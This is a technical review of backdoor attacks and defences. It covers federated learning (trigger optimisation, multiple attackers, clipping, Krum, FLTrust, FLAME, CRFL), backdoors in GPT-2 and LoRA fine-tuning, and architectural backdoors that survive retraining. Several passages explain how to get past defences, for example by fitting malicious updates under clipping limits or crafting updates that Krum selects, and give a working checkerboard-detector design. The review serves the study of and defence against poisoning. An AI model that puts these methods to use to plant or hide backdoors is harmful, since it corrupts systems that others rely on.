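$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y_{\text{target}}\right)$$

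Here $\delta$ is the trigger, $\theta$ is the model's current weights, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error when the target class $y_{\text{target}}$ is treated as the correct answer. Each time the server selects a participant, it sends them the latest global model, so the participant can repeat this search as training proceeds.

According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), fixed triggers often fail because the global model keeps changing. The survey describes A3FL, a 2023 attack, as adapting its trigger adversarially to stay effective in later versions of the model. A trigger fitted only to the current weights could stop working after a few rounds of honest training, so the attacker has to prepare for changes that would weaken it.

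Other attacks optimise the trigger for different purposes. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) cites one that makes the model's internal response to triggered images as different as possible from its response to clean ones. Another adjusts the trigger and the local model together to get past defences, and a third trains a network to generate the trigger. Chameleon (2023) is designed to make the backdoor last by using contrastive learning, which moves some examples closer together in the model's internal representation and others further apart.

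A high success rate is harder to interpret when the attacker has optimised the trigger. A pattern computed to produce the target class may also work on a clean model, as a universal adversarial perturbation does. If an optimised pattern succeeds 95% of the time on a backdoored model and 60% of the time on a clean one, the backdoor accounts for only 35 percentage points of the success rate. Researchers therefore need to test the same pattern on a clean model. Someone also has to add the pattern to each input, so the attacker loses the main advantage of a semantic backdoor.

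### Attackers who do not cooperate

The participants in a distributed attack agree on one trigger and one target class. But several attackers might join the same system without knowing about each other. For example, companies that jointly train a recommendation model might each try to make it favour their own products. Nguyen and colleagues simulated eight uncoordinated attackers, each with its own trigger and target class.

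The table compares eight attackers with one working alone. In both cases, the attackers took part in every round and did not scale their updates. The single-attacker figures are averages over eight triggers, each tested separately. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Attack success, one attacker | Average attack success, eight attackers | Clean accuracy, one attacker | Clean accuracy, eight attackers |
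|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.38% | 84.78% | 87.48% | 84.07% |
| MNIST | 97.18% | 84.75% | 98.86% | 97.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.86% | 76.75% | 77.24% | 76.21% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.29% | 0.02% | 52.86% | 38.32% |

On the three simpler datasets, the attackers interfered with each other, but most of the backdoors still worked. None worked on Tiny-ImageNet, and the researchers suspect that the model was too small, or the dataset had too many classes, for the model to learn the normal task and eight backdoors at once.

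The choice of triggers may have added to the interference. Each of the eight covered 24 pixels in the top left corner, in shapes from 1 by 24 to 24 by 1. If they start at the same pixel, the 4-by-6 and 6-by-4 triggers share 16 of their 24 pixels, yet the model has to learn a different label for each. Attackers who happened to use different parts of the image might interfere less.

The setting is also extreme, because eight of the ten participants the server selected each round were permanent attackers. Even then, most of the backdoors took at least 200 rounds to reach a high success rate, which Nguyen and colleagues concede is impractical.

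They also let each attacker use model replacement once, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly in its own round but had nearly vanished by the next attack. Thirty rounds after the last attack, the average success rate was below 4% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 27.81% on Fashion-MNIST. By contrast, the success rate of a lone attacker's backdoor on CIFAR-10 dropped and then climbed back to nearly 70% after 100 rounds, much like the dip and recovery that Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed.

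On Tiny-ImageNet, the last of the eight one-time attackers had a success rate of 99.30%, probably because the model predicted that attacker's target class for every image, with or without the trigger. Clean accuracy was 0.50%, which is what a model would score by giving the same answer for every image in 200 equally common classes. The attack had made the model useless, which any user would notice.

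### Federated fine-tuning of language models

The evidence that these attacks work on language models is uneven. Xie and colleagues tested theirs on image classifiers and a small network for loan records, and Nguyen and colleagues tested theirs only on image classifiers. Edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin also worked on LSTMs, an older type of text network. Only Zhang and colleagues tested a transformer, the design behind current language models, and they used a GPT-2 with 120 million weights, which is very small by current standards.

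"Neurotoxin: Durable Backdoors in Federated Learning" reports that GPT-2 was easier to backdoor than any other model tested. After the attacker left, the ordinary backdoor persisted much better in GPT-2 than in the LSTM, and Neurotoxin gave no significant further benefit. The researchers conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from large models. However, the attack on GPT-2 began at the start of federated training, while the attack on the LSTM began in round 2,000, so the difference in persistence may not be due to size alone.

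*Attack of the Tails* offers some evidence that larger models are easier to backdoor. It tested the same backdoor on an image classifier and an LSTM at different widths. The narrower versions resisted the attack better but did worse on the normal task. A larger model probably has more room to learn a backdoor without disturbing its ordinary behaviour.

Sending and training every weight of a large language model is expensive, so participants may train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. A common design, known as LoRA, adds the product of two narrow matrices to a large one:

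$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. An adapter with eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$ contains 16,000, and participants send only those to the server.

Model replacement should still work, because its arithmetic applies to any weights that the server averages. A participant can scale the changes to $B$ and $A$ just as it can scale changes to a whole model. Edge-case backdoors should also still work, since they depend on data that honest participants lack and not on which weights the participants train.

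Two other findings are less certain to apply to adapters. Neurotoxin relies on weights that honest participants barely change, and an adapter has far fewer weights to choose from. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' text backdoors lasted partly because the embeddings of rare words seldom changed. If the embeddings are frozen, neither honest participants nor the attacker can change them, so the attacker cannot store a backdoor there. The GPT-2 and LSTM experiments did not test adapters, so they do not show how long a backdoor would survive in one.

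## What a federated server can detect or limit

A server has to inspect updates individually to find a malicious one, and secure aggregation prevents this. An operator can either give up some of the participants' privacy and inspect individual updates, or keep the privacy and use only defences that work on sums of updates.

### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Most of the defences in this section compare participants with one another, so the server must see each participant's update separately. Random noise doesn't require this, because the server can add it to the sum. Clipping, which shrinks any update above a set length, can also work without it if participants clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious participant can skip this step.

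A range proof, which shows cryptographically that a hidden number lies within a certain range, could close that gap by letting a participant prove that its update is short enough without revealing it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggested combining range proofs with secure aggregation, but in 2019 researchers were still working on making them efficient enough. A range proof also covers only the size of an update, so a malicious update of length 0.9 would pass if the limit were 1.0.

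Because large systems run secure aggregation in separate groups, the server could also look for groups with unusual sums. But one malicious update affects its whole group's sum. If 20 participants form ten pairs and four attackers land in different pairs, the attackers are 20% of participants but affect 40% of the sums.

A similar defence, bucketing, averages random groups of updates and then applies a robust rule, such as Krum, to the group averages. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared it with 16 other defences. On MNIST, bucketing had an attack success rate of 81.2% and an accuracy of 48.4%, compared with 76.7% and 89.6% for plain averaging. Bucketing is meant for participants whose data differ, not for secure aggregation, so this is only indirect evidence against comparing groups.

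### Clipping and noise

Clipping leaves an update's direction unchanged and limits its length:

$$\text{clip}(\Delta) = \frac{\Delta}{\max\left(1,\ \|\Delta\|_2 / M\right)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the update, $\|\Delta\|_2$ is its length and $M$ is the limit. In the earlier example of model replacement, the attacker's change of 8.00 moved one weight by 0.08. With a limit of 1.00, the server first shrinks the change to 1.00, so the weight moves by 0.01.

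The limit applies to each participant separately, so eight malicious participants who each submit 1.00 together move the weight by 0.08. A single attacker could also move it that far over eight rounds if honest training did not undo its progress.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. Honest participants could hold correctly labelled copies of those 7s, which made the backdoor harder to insert. The attacker knew the clipping limit and trained its model to stay within it.

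With one attacker in every round, or 3.3% of participants, a limit of 3 on the length of each update largely stopped the attack and hardly affected clean accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server rarely had to shrink them. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise weakened the attack without much loss of accuracy. The paper plots these results but doesn't state exact success rates. Even without a defence, the attack became less effective when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious.

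Participant-level differential privacy also combines clipping and noise, but it is designed to hide each person's contribution. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got a less favourable result with it on their word-prediction task, using 1,000 participants in a round. The server sends the clipping limit to everyone, so the attackers scaled their updates to fit it. With 50 malicious participants (5%), the attack still worked for some trigger sentences. For five of the ten sentences, the backdoored model exceeded the limit of 15 used in the noise tests. At the highest noise level mentioned in the text, the attack still succeeded 25% of the time. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced clean accuracy.

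The two studies used different tasks and different shares of malicious clients, so they don't contradict each other. Clipping works well when the limit on update length can be set above most honest updates but below what the backdoor requires. The digit task seems to have left room for such a limit, while the word-prediction task left little or none for some sentences.

Clipping is also weaker against attackers who return round after round, as the Neurotoxin attacker did to insert lasting backdoors despite a size limit.

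### Krum and the median

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot shift very far. Krum selects the update that is closest to its neighbours. It gives update $g_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $g_i$, $n$ is the number of updates, and $f$ is the number of malicious ones the server wants to tolerate. The update with the lowest score wins.

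Suppose five participants submit changes of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 and 8.00 to one weight, and the last is malicious. If $f$ is 1, Krum compares each change with its two nearest neighbours. The scores are 0.02 for 0.20, 0.85 for 0.90 and about 110 for 8.00, so Krum selects 0.20. It rejects the attack, but also the honest 0.90, which may have come from a participant with unusual data.

An attacker who knows the rule can submit 0.22 instead of 8.00. The malicious update then scores 0.0068, lower than the 0.0104 for 0.20, so Krum selects it. The server doesn't average it with the other updates, so the attacker doesn't need to scale it.

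Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested Krum with 1,000 participants in a single round. The honest models differed widely because the participants had different data. The attacker made every participant it controlled submit a backdoored model close to the current global model, where it was most likely to have near neighbours. Even when the attacker controlled only a tiny fraction of the participants, Krum was very likely to select a backdoored model. Krum also harms privacy, because the selected model can reveal part of one participant's training data.

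The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. In the first example, the median is 0.30, while the average is 1.90. The median therefore resists model replacement, but it can also discard changes that only a few honest participants contribute. If one participant in five uses a certain word, the changes to that word's weight might be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.50. The average is 0.10, but the median is 0, so the model learns nothing about the word.

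This may help explain why the median did badly on word prediction. Without any attack, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' model reached 16.2% accuracy with the median and 19.3% with ordinary averaging. The median would also require a new secure aggregation protocol, since the existing one computes only sums.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured how aggregation rules affect accuracy when there is no attack, using CIFAR-10 and 1,000 participants whose data differed. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging or clipping, 84.2% with the median and 46.9% with Krum. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that score best under Krum's criterion, reached 86.2%. Krum therefore probably loses most of this accuracy because it uses only one participant's update per round.

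### Filtering by direction

Other defences compare the directions of updates. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset of its own to produce a reference update $g_0$. It then gives each participant's update $g_i$ a trust score:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_i \cdot g_0}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ and averages them, using the scores as weights.

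For example, let the server's update be (3, 4), which has length 5. A participant's update of (30, 40) has a score of 1, and the server shrinks it to (3, 4). An update of (0, 10) scores 0.8 and becomes (0, 5), while (4, −3) scores 0 and has no effect. The scaling used in model replacement therefore doesn't help the attacker. But a backdoored model also learns the normal task, so its update can point in much the same direction as an honest one and get a high score.

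FLTrust also needs clean data that resemble the participants' data. This requirement is hard to meet for an application such as a phone keyboard, where federated learning is meant to keep people's messages off the server.

FLAME needs no clean data. It measures the angle between every pair of updates, keeps the main cluster and discards the outliers. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length and adds noise to the resulting model. Like Krum, it assumes that most participants are honest. It can still discard an update from an honest participant with unusual data, or keep an attacker's update that points in an ordinary direction.

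Comparing every pair of participants also requires a lot of computation when there are many of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that a round in a production system can include up to 5,000 participants, which would give about 12.5 million pairs. Each comparison would involve two lists with as many numbers as the model has weights.

### Certified limits

CRFL (2021) provides a mathematical guarantee about individual predictions, whereas a filter that has stopped every attack so far may fail against the next one. During training, the server clips the global model's weights and adds noise to them. For each prediction, CRFL takes a vote among many noisy copies of the finished model. Both steps use only the global model, so CRFL doesn't need access to individual updates.

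The guarantee depends on how clearly one answer wins the vote. In a simplified example, 1,000 copies vote on an image of a 7, and 900 answer "7" while 100 answer "1". If an attack of a given strength can provably change at most 300 votes, "7" still wins by at least 600 to 400. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe certified defences in general as giving a guarantee for each test input, as long as the number of malicious participants, or the change to the input, stays below a threshold. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs with a close vote.

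The noise needed for the guarantee also makes the model less accurate. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, CRFL reached 64.1% without an attack, 22.5 percentage points below plain averaging. Certified defences also require more memory on participants' devices, which is a problem for phones.

### Repairing the global model

The server can also try to remove a backdoor from the global model after training. This is compatible with secure aggregation because the server always has the global model. One way is to prune the neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, but this requires clean data, and the server has no training data. It could ask participants which neurons are inactive on their data, but malicious participants could lie to protect the backdoor.

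Other repair methods have trouble with semantic backdoors. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse works only for pixel patterns in image classifiers with few classes. Their word predictor chooses from 50,000 words, so a search that treats each possible output as a target would have to run 50,000 times. The server may also have to repeat any repair, because an attacker can reinsert the backdoor in a later round.

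*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) includes an adaptive attack on a defence that combines fine-tuning and pruning. The paper predicts that the attack would succeed, because the same researchers had already broken one of the two components, but it doesn't test the attack on the combination.

### Comparing the defences

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the defences under the same conditions. The table shows their results for the setting closest to ordinary federated learning, in which participants have different mixes of classes and train for several passes over their data in each round. Each figure is an average over seven attacks, including BadNets, the distributed backdoor attack, model replacement, edge-case backdoors and Neurotoxin.

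| Defence | Needs single updates? | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No | 55.8% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| Clipping | Not if participants clip their own | 58.3% | 70.1% | 68.3% | 90.3% |
| Krum | Yes | 10.5% | 55.2% | 45.8% | 86.7% |
| Multi-Krum | Yes | 8.2% | 71.9% | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| Median | Yes | 59.2% | 74.3% | 49.7% | 92.1% |
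| FLTrust | Yes | 45.1% | 71.5% | 13.8% | 91.9% |
| FLAME | Yes | 20.3% | 68.9% | 40.3% | 96.8% |
| CRFL | No | 58.7% | 61.7% | 75.8% | 81.3% |

None of these defences worked well on both datasets. Multi-Krum almost eliminated the attacks on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST they succeeded more than half the time. FLTrust did far better on MNIST. FLAME was more consistent, though a 40.3% attack success rate is still high. Defences that don't require individual updates barely reduced attack success.

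Clipping did much worse here than on the digit task in 2019. One likely reason is that BadNets, the most successful attack in the benchmark, doesn't scale its updates, so the server can learn little from their length. Every participant also took part in every round, so the attackers could keep renewing the backdoor. CRFL's result does not contradict its guarantee, because the attacks may have exceeded its threshold.

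The averages probably understate the danger from the strongest attacks, because one of the seven is label flipping, which has no trigger and succeeded only 9.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, averaged over all defences and settings. BadNets succeeded 74.2% of the time.

These attacks are also fixed in advance, while a real attacker could adapt to the defence. *Hammer and Anvil* tests seven defences, including Krum, against attackers who know how the defence works and optimise against it. With a ResNet18 model on CIFAR-10, one or two malicious participants out of 20 were enough to break most of them. The low success rate of attacks on Krum in the benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an informed attacker. The researchers expect four newer filters, MARS, MASA, BART-FL and AlignIns, to fail for similar reasons, but did not test them.

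*BackFed* (2025), another benchmark, also reports that recent defences fail in previously hidden ways when client participation is realistic and attackers adapt their triggers. It finds that older methods still suffice under some conditions.

### How many participants can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that earlier research exaggerated the threat by assuming too many malicious participants. Studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy typically assumed 20% to 50%. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control 25% of them. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for an attacker who only poisons data, and at most 0.01% for one who manipulates updates.

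The lower figure reflects how hard it is to break into the devices. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each, rent access to a network of infected devices or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid security software and keep up with changes to the training code. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, before any other costs. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with this much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

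When the share of malicious participants is this small, the server rarely selects one. In the handwriting experiment, the server chose 50 of 34,000 participants per round. If 0.01% are malicious, it selects an average of one malicious participant every 200 rounds, or two or three in the 500-round run. With clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the extreme values), attacks at realistic shares reduced accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. Clipping worked about as well as the rules that require more computation.

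Plain averaging was less secure, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much. Its introduction reports that model poisoning by 0.01% of participants reduced handwriting accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, while its results section reports a loss of about two points. The difference matters because, according to the paper, deployed systems used only plain averaging at the time.

The limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are estimates based on surveys and discussions among experts, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google Research. But the cost argument is reasonable, and it also applies to backdoors, since attackers have to break into the same devices whatever they want the model to do.

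The experimental results don't apply to backdoors in the same way, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower overall accuracy. Those attacks have to change the model's answers to many kinds of input, while a backdoor changes its answers to only a few. In an appendix, they acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though it doesn't affect overall accuracy in an unprotected system.

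Model replacement can backdoor an undefended system even when very few participants are malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attack on a model trained on Reddit data worked against plain averaging with about 0.01% of participants, and being selected once was enough to insert the backdoor.

Clipping is more useful when few participants are malicious. The attack on differential privacy needed 50 malicious participants in a round of 1,000. If 0.01% of the population is malicious, a round of that size has one attacker every ten rounds on average, and the server mixes that attacker's clipped update with 999 others. The edge-case attacks needed 0.5% to 1% of participants, and the Neurotoxin attacker took part in many consecutive rounds. Attackers at the shares Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic would struggle to meet any of these conditions, but researchers would need to test clipped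 backdoors at those shares to be sure.

In a federation of organisations, such as 20 hospitals or banks, every member might take part in every round. A single malicious member would then be 5% of the participants each time, the lower of the two shares at which *Hammer and Anvil* reports breaking most defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. An attacker would have to control a member's systems for a long time, not just steal data once. This protection depends on the members' honesty and security, since the server's filters may not stop a member who knows how they work.

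## How a model's architecture can carry a backdoor through retraining

Reflection backdoors and federated backdoors are stored in a model's weights, so retraining from scratch on clean data removes them. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues built image classifiers with a backdoor that survives this retraining. They added a few fixed operations to the network's definition. When the image contains a small black-and-white checkerboard, these operations add a very large number to a late layer, which outweighs the network's normal calculation and usually makes its answer wrong.

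In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) compare an architectural backdoor to a malicious gate in a computer chip that does nothing until a secret input activates it. They credit Bober-Irizar and colleagues with the name Model Architectural Backdoor (MAB). They also describe two related attacks. In one, by Goldwasser and colleagues, an extra component checks the input for a digital signature. In the other, by Li, Hua and colleagues, the attacker inserts the backdoor into an already compiled network.

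### A copied model definition

The attack relies on the fact that people who need an image classifier often load a standard design from a library or copy its code from a public repository. An attacker can publish such code with a small change. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) points out that copies already differ for innocent reasons. For example, the version of ResNet18 in one popular library matches neither the original paper nor a widely copied community version. A user who spotted an unfamiliar step would therefore have little reason to suspect an attack.

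Bober-Irizar and colleagues restrict their attacker to standard components that any model definition can contain. The attacker can't run other code on the victim's computer, control the weights after handing over the model, or decide which weights the victim trains.

### The checkerboard detector

The group explains the design using AlexNet. The first part of this network turns an image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where certain features appear. A pooling step then shrinks each map to 6 by 6 by averaging neighbouring values, and the last layers use the result to choose a class. The attacker replaces the pooling step with one that also receives the original image, runs a detector on it, and adds the detector's output to the shrunken feature maps.

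The first version of the detector responds to a 3-by-3 block of white pixels. It applies a steep function to every pixel, so that white pixels give large values, and then replaces each value with the smallest one in the surrounding 3-by-3 area. The result is large only where the whole area is white. The detector's weakness is that white patches also occur in ordinary photographs.

The improved version therefore requires white and black pixels in the same small area. It calculates

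$$A = \text{avg}\left[(e^{\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\right] \times \text{avg}\left[(e^{-\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\right]$$

where $x$ is a pixel's brightness on a scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), and "avg" is the average over a 3-by-3 area. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$ are fixed in advance. The first average is large if the area contains white pixels, and the second is large if it contains black ones. Multiplying them gives a large score only if both are present.

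With $\beta = \delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, a white pixel contributes $(e-1)^{10}$, or about 224, to the first average. A grey pixel contributes 0 and a black one about 0.01. In the second average, the values for black and white are swapped. A checkerboard with five white and four black pixels has averages of about 124.7 and 99.7, so its score is about 12,400.

| 3-by-3 area | First average | Second average | Score |
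|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, five white and four black pixels | 124.7 | 99.7 | about 12,400 |
| All white | 224.4 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| All grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard with pixels of 0.8 and −0.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 14 |
| Sharp edge, six white and three black pixels | 149.6 | 74.8 | about 11,200 |

Bober-Irizar and colleagues give these constants only for the white-block version, not the checkerboard version, so the scores are illustrative. Their formula is unclear about whether to take the tenth power before or after averaging. It has to come before, as in the white-block version, because otherwise the checkerboard would score about 0.000003 while the all-white block would still score 2.3.

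The last two rows of the table show that the formula responds to pure black and pure white close together, however the pixels are arranged. It uses averages, which ignore arrangement, so a sharp edge between black and white scores almost as much as the checkerboard, while even a slightly paler checkerboard scores only 14. Photographs rarely have pure black and pure white so close together, but ordinary scanned pages with black print on white paper would probably set off the detector all the time.

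### What the large number does

The layer after the pooling step multiplies its inputs by learned weights. If one input is normally 3 and its weight is 0.02, it contributes 0.06. If the detector adds 12,400 to that input, the contribution rises to about 248. If the weight is −0.02, the contribution falls from −0.06 to about −248. In both cases, the trigger has more effect on the result than everything else in the image.

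The attacker doesn't know in advance which weights will be positive, so it can't predict which class the trigger will favor. But once training has set the weights, the trigger affects every image in much the same way, and the model tends to put all triggered images in one class.

### What the backdoor needs to survive

Bober-Irizar and colleagues set out three requirements, the third of which applies only if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

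In their 2022 preprint, Bober-Irizar and colleagues require an architectural backdoor to have a path from the input to the output with no learned weights that could cancel the trigger. Their own attack doesn't meet this requirement, because the detector's output passes through AlexNet's last layers, which have learned weights. In the version published in 2023 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, they relax the rule and let the detector feed the output indirectly if ordinary training images rarely activate it.

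The way training adjusts weights explains this exception. Take a neuron that computes $z = w(h + A)$, where $h$ is an ordinary feature, $A$ is the detector's output and $w$ is a learned weight. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error, training changes $w$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,(h + A)$$

If $A$ is zero for every training image, the weight changes exactly as it would without the detector, so the network doesn't learn to resist the trigger from the training data.

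If $A$ is often large, counteracting it can lower the training loss, and the network can do this without losing the ordinary features. Suppose the detector adds the same $A$ to two features with values of 3 and 1, and a neuron gives them weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The total is 0.5(3 + $A$) − 0.5(1 + $A$) = 1, whatever $A$ is, so the trigger no longer affects this neuron. In some of the group's designs, training did disable the backdoor. This can happen, for example, when the network learns a second function equal to the backdoor and subtracts it.

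The path also has to start at the original image, because the attacker can't predict what numbers a checkerboard will produce after several layers with unknown weights. Two training runs on the same data can put the same filter in different positions, so the tenth feature map might show edges in one run and patches of colour in the next.

The detector must work regardless of the model's weights. The checkerboard detector consists only of exponentials, averages and fixed constants, so it gives the same score before and after retraining. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that fixed operations could also form logic gates for detecting other patterns. Langford and colleagues later built such gates.

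To control which wrong answer the model gives, the attacker also needs unequal connections to the output classes. In a normal classifier, the last layer connects to every class in the same way, and before training only random weights distinguish the classes, so a number added before that layer can't favour a class of the attacker's choice. The CVPR paper briefly reports a variant that adds the number to only one class's output. This variant always produces that class after retraining, but its unusual output layer is easier to spot. The main experiments use the version that only causes errors.

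### Using the model as supplied

The group compared its backdoor with BadNets and with the handcrafted backdoors of Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, in which the attacker directly edits a trained network's weights. Every test used a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the bottom left corner as the trigger. Because the attack has no target class, the researchers measured triggered accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model still classifies correctly. A lower figure means a more effective attack.

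In the simplest test, the victim uses the attacker's trained model without changing it. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Clean divided by triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% | 1.05 |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% | 8.06 |
| Handcrafted weights | 77.0% | 19.6% | 3.93 |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% | 8.02 |

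The architectural backdoor reduces accuracy on triggered inputs to the level of guessing and lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. BadNets is about as effective and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, so an attacker who expects the victim to leave the weights unchanged gains nothing by changing the architecture.

These are best cases, because the researchers trained 50 models for each attack and kept the one with the highest ratio among those with at least 75% clean accuracy, as a real attacker could. They report using VGG-11, but Langford and colleagues, who include four of the five original researchers, list the same figures under AlexNet, so it is unclear which network was used.

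### Fine-tuning on another country's signs

In the second test, the attacker publishes a backdoored model for German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tunes it on Belgian ones. Fine-tuning is a natural choice because the victim has only 3,158 Belgian images, compared with 19,829 German ones.

Fine-tuning removed the handcrafted backdoor within a single epoch and weakened the BadNets backdoor more slowly. The architectural backdoor still worked when the published run ended, after about 20 epochs. The group shows these results as graphs without stating the accuracies.

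BadNets may have lasted as long as it did because the two tasks were similar. The researchers chose ten classes from each country and matched them as closely as they could. For example, stop signs kept the same output, while the output for German 30 km/h signs became the output for Belgian 70 km/h signs. Many of the weights learned from German signs were therefore already suited to Belgian ones, and fine-tuning may not have changed them much.

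The architectural backdoor's triggered accuracy sometimes jumped during fine-tuning. Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain that the model gave the same answer for all triggered images, but that answer sometimes changed. If 20% of test images were stop signs and the model called every triggered image a stop sign, its triggered accuracy would be 20%. If it then switched to a class that made up 5% of the images, its triggered accuracy would drop to 5%, although the backdoor would be no stronger.

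### Retraining from scratch on faces

In the hardest test for the attacker, the victim kept only the architecture. The attacker trained VGG-11 models with each of the three backdoors on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images. The victim then retrained the network from scratch on an unrelated task, using photographs of 12 celebrities from the IMDB-Wiki dataset.

After retraining, the checkerboard affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than it affected a model that had never had a backdoor. It still reduced the accuracy of the model with the architectural backdoor to chance, about 8% if the 12 people are equally common.

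The researchers trained each model 50 times and compared the drops in accuracy using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of results could come from the same distribution. Only the architectural backdoor produced a drop significantly different from that of an unattacked model. The paper describes this drop as eightfold in one passage and tenfold in another. With a triggered accuracy of 8.3%, the clean accuracy would be about 67% in the first case and 83% in the second.

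When the checkerboard trigger was added to four sample photographs, of Leighton Meester, Jim Parsons, Jon Hamm and Reese Witherspoon, a retrained model with the architectural backdoor identified all four as Will Smith with 100% confidence. The attacker had not chosen Will Smith, and another training run could well have produced a different name.

The same photographs suggest that the backdoor makes the model perform worse on clean images. Without the trigger, the backdoored model was 37% confident about Parsons and 80% about Witherspoon, while a model without a backdoor was 91% and 100% confident. The group describes the loss of accuracy on clean images as modest. A victim training on a new dataset would have no earlier result for comparison and might conclude that the task was difficult.

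The backdoor also survived retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs.

### Why survival is likely but not certain

Langford and colleagues are more cautious about the original design than the 2022 preprint is. They write that it activates only some of the time and that training can disable it, so whether it survives depends on chance. The results over 50 runs do not rule this out. Their error bars show the interquartile range, the middle half of the runs, so a backdoor that failed in a few runs would hardly change the graph.

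The main cause is the imperfect detector, which gives a small response to many images without the trigger, such as the 2.3 for a white block in the worked example. During training, the network learns to allow for the average amount of this leakage. That adjustment has little effect on the trigger, whose score is thousands of times higher. But the more often ordinary images produce a strong response, the more training tends to weaken the whole path.

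Because of the leakage, the attacker has to add the detector before training. If the detector were added to a trained network, the later layers would receive small extra numbers that their weights had never adjusted to, and clean accuracy would fall. This doesn't matter when the victim retrains the model anyway, but it means the attacker can't simply modify a popular pretrained model. Langford and colleagues also note that the design uses operations that ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, does not support.

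### Searching for backdoored architectures

Someone reading the model's definition might notice an extra connection from the image to a late layer. Bober-Irizar and colleagues therefore tried to find a less conspicuous backdoor using neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good network design. Networks designed this way are often so irregular that one more strange connection would not stand out.

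They modified DARTS, a search method that adjusts the architecture by gradient descent, much as ordinary training adjusts weights. The search normally tries to reduce the error on validation images. The group added a term for the difference between the errors on clean and triggered images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the error on clean validation images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}}$ is the error on the same images with the trigger. Errors of 0.30 and 0.33 give $0.30 - 0.33 = -0.03$, and the search selects for lower values. The printed formula reverses the two terms, but only the order used here fits the group's explanation that a negative value means worse performance on triggered images. An earlier attempt that maximised only the error on triggered images produced networks that did badly on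 all images.

On MNIST, the term did become negative, so the search had found architectures that were slightly worse at classifying triggered images. The difference was too small to change many answers, and all of these backdoors disappeared within a few epochs of fine-tuning. The only ones that survived responded to impossible inputs, such as negative pixel values in a model whose pixels are always positive. A negative-pixel trigger meets the requirement that training images should not activate the detector, since no training image contains a negative pixel. But it would be of little use, because an ordinary image file can't contain negative pixels either.

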